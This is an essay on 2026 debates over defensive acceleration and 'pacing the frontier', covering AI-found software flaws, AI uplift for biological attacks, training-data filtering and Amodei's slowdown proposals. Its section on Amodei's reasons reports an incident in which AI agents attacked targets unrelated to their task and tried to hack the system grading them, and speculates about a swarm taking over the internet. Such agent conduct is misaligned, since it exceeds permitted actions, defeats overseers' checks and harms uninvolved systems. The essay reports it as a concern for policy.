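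Supporters of defensive acceleration can fairly count the PHP case as a success. With AI's help, defenders found the flaws, showed that they were dangerous and prepared the largest hosts. Several teams found the same flaws independently, which suggests that defenders who search with good models will often find what attackers would find. Critics can answer that attackers may have found the flaws too, and that the outcome depended on two flaws being hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, attackers could have done much more damage in the four days between the first attempts and the patch.

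The events of 2026 also offer little support for the view that defense makes restriction unnecessary. Defenders had a head start only because Anthropic withheld its model and the PHP team kept its patch secret. Both were temporary restrictions of the kind Toner supports, and neither required a halt.

A halt would have given defenders more time, but at the pace of 2026, an extra year would have let maintainers patch only about 1,200 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported, roughly a quarter of the November backlog. Attackers could have used that year to search for flaws with the models they already had. More maintainers, more automatic updates and more proofs would speed up defense whether or not governments agreed to a halt, and without them much of the extra time would be wasted.

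## Whether defenses against biological attack can keep up

A browser maker can send a software fix to every user within days, but nobody can protect people from a new disease that quickly. Both sides of the dispute treat biology as the hardest case for defense. MIRI uses it as its example of a threat that may be too difficult to defend against, and Dario Amodei raised it in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models.

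### Why attack may be cheaper than protection

A pathogen copies itself, and each infected person can pass it on at no cost to the attacker. Vaccines and masks don't copy themselves, so someone has to make each one and deliver it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls biological risks "offense-dominant" for this kind of reason. (SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological dangers.)

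Suppose officials notice a new disease when 100 people have it, and infections double every five days. If nothing slows the disease, infections will double 20 times in 100 days, reaching about 105 million. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behavior, but a disease can still spread widely before a defense that takes months to produce is ready.

SecureBio points out that an AI can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, whereas a biological attack requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. Each of these gives other people a chance to notice or intervene before the attack. A contagious disease could also spread back to the attacker's own country, which should deter most governments, though not a group willing to die. According to a policy analysis summarized in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information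 and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state program because they can't block it.

An attack is therefore cheap only for someone who can already do the laboratory work. Researchers have begun to test how far AI lowers that skill barrier.

### How much AI helps novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that modeled the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

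The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but so few people in either group finished that it can't rule out a moderate one.

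AI helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

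One explanation for the gap between the two studies is "tacit knowledge", skill acquired only through practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with AI and found another explanation. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that required no laboratory skill, and models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find that AI helps participants more. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience was always a weak safeguard.

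Developers' own trials also show improvement without complete success. *Section 2*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a planning exercise in which participants who used the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier Claude model. Nobody produced a complete plan. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models were answering biology questions better but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

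Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two dangers. The first is that a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 can do this but treats the model as if it could. The second is that a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't. Its reviewers found that the model had few original ideas, judged its own work poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agrees that the model probably can't replace these experts, but considers the tests too shallow to assess stronger models.

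Any of these results is hard to turn into a probability of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast is only a judgment, but it suggests that AI's help is one of several things an attacker would need.

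### Whether open-weight models have crossed the same line

Anthropic first released models with extra biological safeguards in May 2025. Open-weight models have since surpassed those models on tests. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, which would put it well ahead of the models of May 2025. In November, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model that scored above human experts on two tests of knowledge about viruses and other pathogens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

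Such scores don't prove that the models can guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic added its safeguards as a precaution, before anyone had shown that a model could do this. But if the precaution was justified, Toner's adaptation buffer for known pathogens has probably ended, because people can now download models of similar ability.

Closed models have much stronger protection than open-weight ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models with dangerous requests. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and the open-weight models fell well short of the top. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, but anyone who has the weights can remove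 that behavior with further training.

Closed models' safeguards can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic's filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic could at least close that gap once it noticed.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

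*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing text about misusable biology from the training data would keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They still did poorly on those questions after further training meant to restore the knowledge, which ran for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

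Filtering a model's training data is much better than training the model to refuse. But a filtered model may still be able to use a document that someone gives it, and an attacker with more data or patience could continue the training.

Developers have also filtered the training data of specialized models that learn from genetic or protein data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2 and ESM3-open both left out data on many viruses, and that further training on such data can restore some of the missing abilities. It also cites an encouraging result from language models, where filtering reduced ability in the excluded subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. However, the largest model in that work had 1.8 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion.

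Better AI could weaken these protections. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents may help people undo the safeguards on open biological models. Some developers withhold their tools entirely. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from published descriptions. If agents can do this, withholding a tool will only delay its spread.

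### The main defenses and how long they take

The earliest defense is to check orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. Many do so voluntarily, and free software is available, so the main expense is staff time spent on suspicious orders. But a customer can look for a company that doesn't check. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that check orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In Anthropic's tests, models could get some designs past the checks but did not reliably produce designs that would also work.

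If an attacker gets through, the next task is to detect the outbreak. The United States has tested sewage for signs of disease since 2020, and it also tests wastewater from aircraft and samples from volunteer travelers. Most of this testing looks for known diseases. Reading all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more. The sewage network costs about $125 million a year, and in 2025 the White House proposed cutting that to about $25 million.

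Masks work against any disease that spreads through the air, if people already have them. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million respirators, which are masks that filter fine particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators would reduce the number needed. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, at about $30 per respirator.

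Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill germs in indoor air without relying on people to wear masks. An American engineering society published a standard for this in 2023, but it is voluntary. A portable filter for one room costs a few hundred dollars and works the day it arrives, but refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take years.

Vaccines are slower still once an outbreak begins. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has since set a target of having a vaccine ready for first approval within 100 days. Developing vaccines before an outbreak can save much of that time. When Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda in 2024, doctors began giving people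 an experimental vaccine within ten days of the announcement, because one already existed. Toner would invest in vaccines and drugs that work against many related viruses. But in August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers can adapt fastest.

The costs and times below are rough, and the times assume that governments start now with steady funding.

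| Defense | Cost | Time to deploy | Works on an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order checks | Mostly staff time | Months in one country, longer worldwide | Only if it resembles a known one |
| Sewage and air-travel testing | About $125 million a year for the US sewage network | Running now for known diseases, years for broader testing | Only with broader testing |
| Stockpiled respirators | $1.5 billion for 50 million workers | One to two years | Yes, if it spreads through the air |
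| Cleaner indoor air | A few hundred dollars per room for a portable filter | Days for one room, years for a country | Yes, if it spreads through the air |
| New vaccine | Billions of dollars | 100 days (target), 326 days (achieved), then months to supply everyone | No, developers must identify it first |

AI could speed up some of this work. In an exercise described in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done it without the model. But the delay in vaccines in 2020 came from testing and manufacturing, which took up most of the year. Moderna had settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the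 virus's sequence. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory to use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

### Passive defenses and the threat that gets past them

Masks and clean air can stop an epidemic without stopping every infection, because an outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 3 others, cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, and masks cut what remains by 45%. The number falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.99, so the outbreak slowly dies out, though neither measure would have been enough alone. The imaginary pandemic that opens Buterin's *d/acc* ends this way.

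Even partial success would give other defenses more time. If these measures stretched the doubling time in the earlier example from 5 days to 20, there would be about 3,200 infections after 100 days instead of 105 million. A vaccine that met CEPI's target would then arrive before most people had been exposed.

Passive defenses also partly address the worry about many threats at once. Protecting people from ten airborne diseases would take ten vaccines but only one set of air filters. Because the filters also reduce colds and flu, a government can justify paying for them even if no attack comes.

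How well these defenses work depends on how a disease spreads. With a disease as contagious as measles, where each person can infect 12 others, the same two measures would still leave each person infecting about 4. They would do little against a disease that doesn't travel through the air. A human attacker may lack the expertise to create whatever disease they like, and Anthropic's findings suggest that current models can't make up for that. But MIRI's argument concerns a superintelligence, which could study the defenses and look for something that gets past them. Nothing in the table addresses that threat.

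The more immediate problem in defending against human attackers is lack of time. A halt would come too late to restore the buffer against known pathogens, but it could postpone AI that replaces the experts needed to develop new ones, giving governments more time to install filters and fill stockpiles.

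## July to December 2026: from pausing AI to pacing it

By the summer of 2026, people who build frontier AI were also asking for more time. One of them was Dario Amodei, who had written in January that nobody could slow AI much.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed that essay on January 26, quoting Amodei's description of the coming years as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, others would build much the same thing almost as soon. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He did see a way to gain a little time, which was to deny those countries advanced chips and spend some of the resulting lead on caution. (The same essay calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling".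 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had said much the same about the belief that a race is inevitable.)

Anthropic's position had softened by June. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, quotes the company as saying the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that a moratorium would work only if every government and every firm in the computer industry obeyed it, and that some did not want to. MIRI disputes that everyone would have to comply, because it expects chip controls to work on those outside the agreement too.

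### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the total at more than 1,290 and listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever as signatories.

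Most of their colleagues did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind's.

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI but did not call for a slowdown. A reader quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets developed in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a halt is a very slow pace, so people who disagree about how slow to go could still support the same tools.

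### Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and the reply that it is too late

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and said he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were also promoting a bill against new AI computing capacity. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon editorial opposing both proposals, says the bill would ban building more of this capacity in the United States, as well as related exports.

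A ban like that would restrict hardware but not algorithms. Developers could still train on the chips they had. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, they could keep advancing for some time.

The Free Beacon's main objection is that treaties don't stop technologies from spreading, and its editorial cites the four countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It credits American power for the slow spread of those weapons, arguing that most allies chose not to build a bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. This is a reasonable account of the history, but it doesn't show that the spread of a technology is inevitable. If security guarantees kept capable countries from building the bomb, governments can hold a technology back by offering the right incentives. The editorial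 argues that Washington can't offer such a guarantee for AI, since cyberattacks are already constant and no sensible leader would give up good defensive tools on a promise that somebody else would punish the attacker.

It also argues that the pause comes too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an automated hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a reason not to try to recall existing models, but it isn't a reason against limiting the computing power available to build the next ones.

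The objection to acting alone is stronger. An American ban would let other countries pass the leading American companies, though a ban on exporting chips would slow those countries too. The editorial calls for Americans to stay ahead at finding and fixing software flaws, which is the usual case for defense.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

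Amodei's other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

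He thought a pause had made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for one in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

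The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

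Parekh (2026) summarizes the details in a newsletter, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. For the second step, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on a model's capabilities to limits on computing power, which he considers easier to game. For instance, a model able to break out of the usual test environments would need certified evidence of its good behavior before release. He also suggests exempting the companies from antitrust law so that they can coordinate. For the third step, he ranks four possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, shared testing before release would be hard to enforce, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is barely possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

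Other AI leaders responded quickly. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. According to Parekh, the head of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against the idea two days earlier.

People who call AI unstoppable often assume that a company's rivals will never slow down with it. Those statements are only some evidence against that assumption, because none of them bound a company to do anything.

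### Speed limits and a six-week delay

Amodei published a sequel on November 30 that proposed a law and described several things Anthropic was already doing. The law would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. It would also require outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. The new element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which it could not use that model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

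Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its goals match what its makers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

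Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists further measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of which its models had found.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. All three are reasons not to want a halt, but only the first bears on whether one is feasible. That reason assumes that authoritarian states would keep building AI, which is the point in dispute. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

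A week later he softened his position. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports him saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted such an agreement would last. He preferred to combine national rules, chip export controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which might gain one or two years if things went well. In January he had doubted that anyone could slow AI, but by December he doubted how long countries would keep an agreement to stop.

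### What the delays are worth

Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and research continues during it, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

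The waiting period has a larger effect because it would apply to every new model and would restrict the research itself. The group estimates that if Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the group generously assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

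The two-to-three-day figure is a fair reason not to count six weeks without training as six weeks gained for society. But it doesn't measure everything the delay was for, since stronger security and better alignment could be worth having even if the next model arrived on the same day.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to that driver slowing to 85.

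Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time people need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

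This plan uses negotiations to find out whether China would refuse, whereas Amodei assumes it would in his statement about infeasibility. If the negotiations failed, the United States would have used up part of its lead. There were small signs in the autumn that talks were possible. Amodei writes in his sequel that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles the first, modest measures that MIRI had suggested.

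### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the idea in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

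Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies toward reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. A limit that mostly reflected pre-training might also miss upgrades by followers, like those of Z.ai and Moonshot.

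### Whether pacing helps China or the leading companies

*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks pacing would damage America's chances of doing either. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Leavy adds that Qwen, a Chinese open model, had three billion downloads in six months.

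But China took the lead in open models before anyone began pacing AI, and according to Parekh the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which probably excludes the makers of the best American open models. Leavy's worry about superintelligence is harder to answer. Amodei accepts it too, since by Parekh's account he thinks democracies can pace AI only as far as their lead allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back.

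Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading" means. A slightly better model does not obviously produce military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If small leads matter little, pacing gives up less than Leavy supposes.

Karpf (2026) complains instead, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A law requiring the testing Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent in an office where the staff earn several times as much as they do, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

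Karpf writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He objects to letting the industry write the rules, and a government that agreed with him could still slow AI down. But slowing it may concentrate power in another way. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of international restraint would centralize AI development, which Buterin also fears.

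### What pacing does to the adaptation buffer

Suppose the leading companies would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months, and an open-weight developer would publish a model with the same capability 6 months later. The leaders then agree to slow down and reach it in month 16 instead. A defense takes 24 months to deploy. The outcome depends on how much the open-weight developer also slows down and when work on the defense starts. All the numbers are invented except the six-month lag, which is close to Barry's October estimate for hacking.

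| Case | Leaders reach it | Widely available | Buffer | Exposure if work starts now | Exposure if work starts when leaders reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pacing | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Only the leaders slow | Month 16 | Month 18 | 2 months | 6 months | 22 months |
| Followers slow half as much | Month 16 | Month 20 | 4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
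| Followers slow equally | Month 16 | Month 22 | 6 months | 2 months | 18 months |

If only the leaders slow down, attackers still get the capability on the same date. Defenders who started early gain nothing, and those who wait for a leader to demonstrate the danger have four months less to prepare. If the follower slows equally, the buffer is the same length but starts and ends four months later. The delay helps only people who use the extra months, which is another reason to want the early forecasts that Toner recommends.

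In this example, the leaders can slow by at most six months without losing the lead. If they took eight months longer, the follower would publish the capability first, leaving no buffer. On Raschka's general index, the lag in early December was about three months, so the leaders may have less room to slow down than the example allows.

If the leading AI developers slowed down, those behind them would probably slow somewhat too, even without agreeing to, because they learn from the leaders. Export controls and limits on distillation are meant to slow them further, so these measures matter more to a pacing plan than they might seem to.

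Delaying a model's release, unlike delaying its training, lengthens the buffer. A company that trains a model on schedule but keeps it private can lend it to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while followers can't collect its answers. In December Anthropic was delaying both releases and training, so its pause on releases worked to lengthen the buffer while its training delay worked to shorten it, however slightly.

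The buffer matters less for loss of control, where the danger could begin as soon as any developer builds the system. In the example, leaders who slow down alone still delay that moment by four months, as long as they remain first. Those months would count toward the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But if Lifland is right that making the risk very small takes many years, the leaders would lose their lead long before then, and the followers would have to slow down too.
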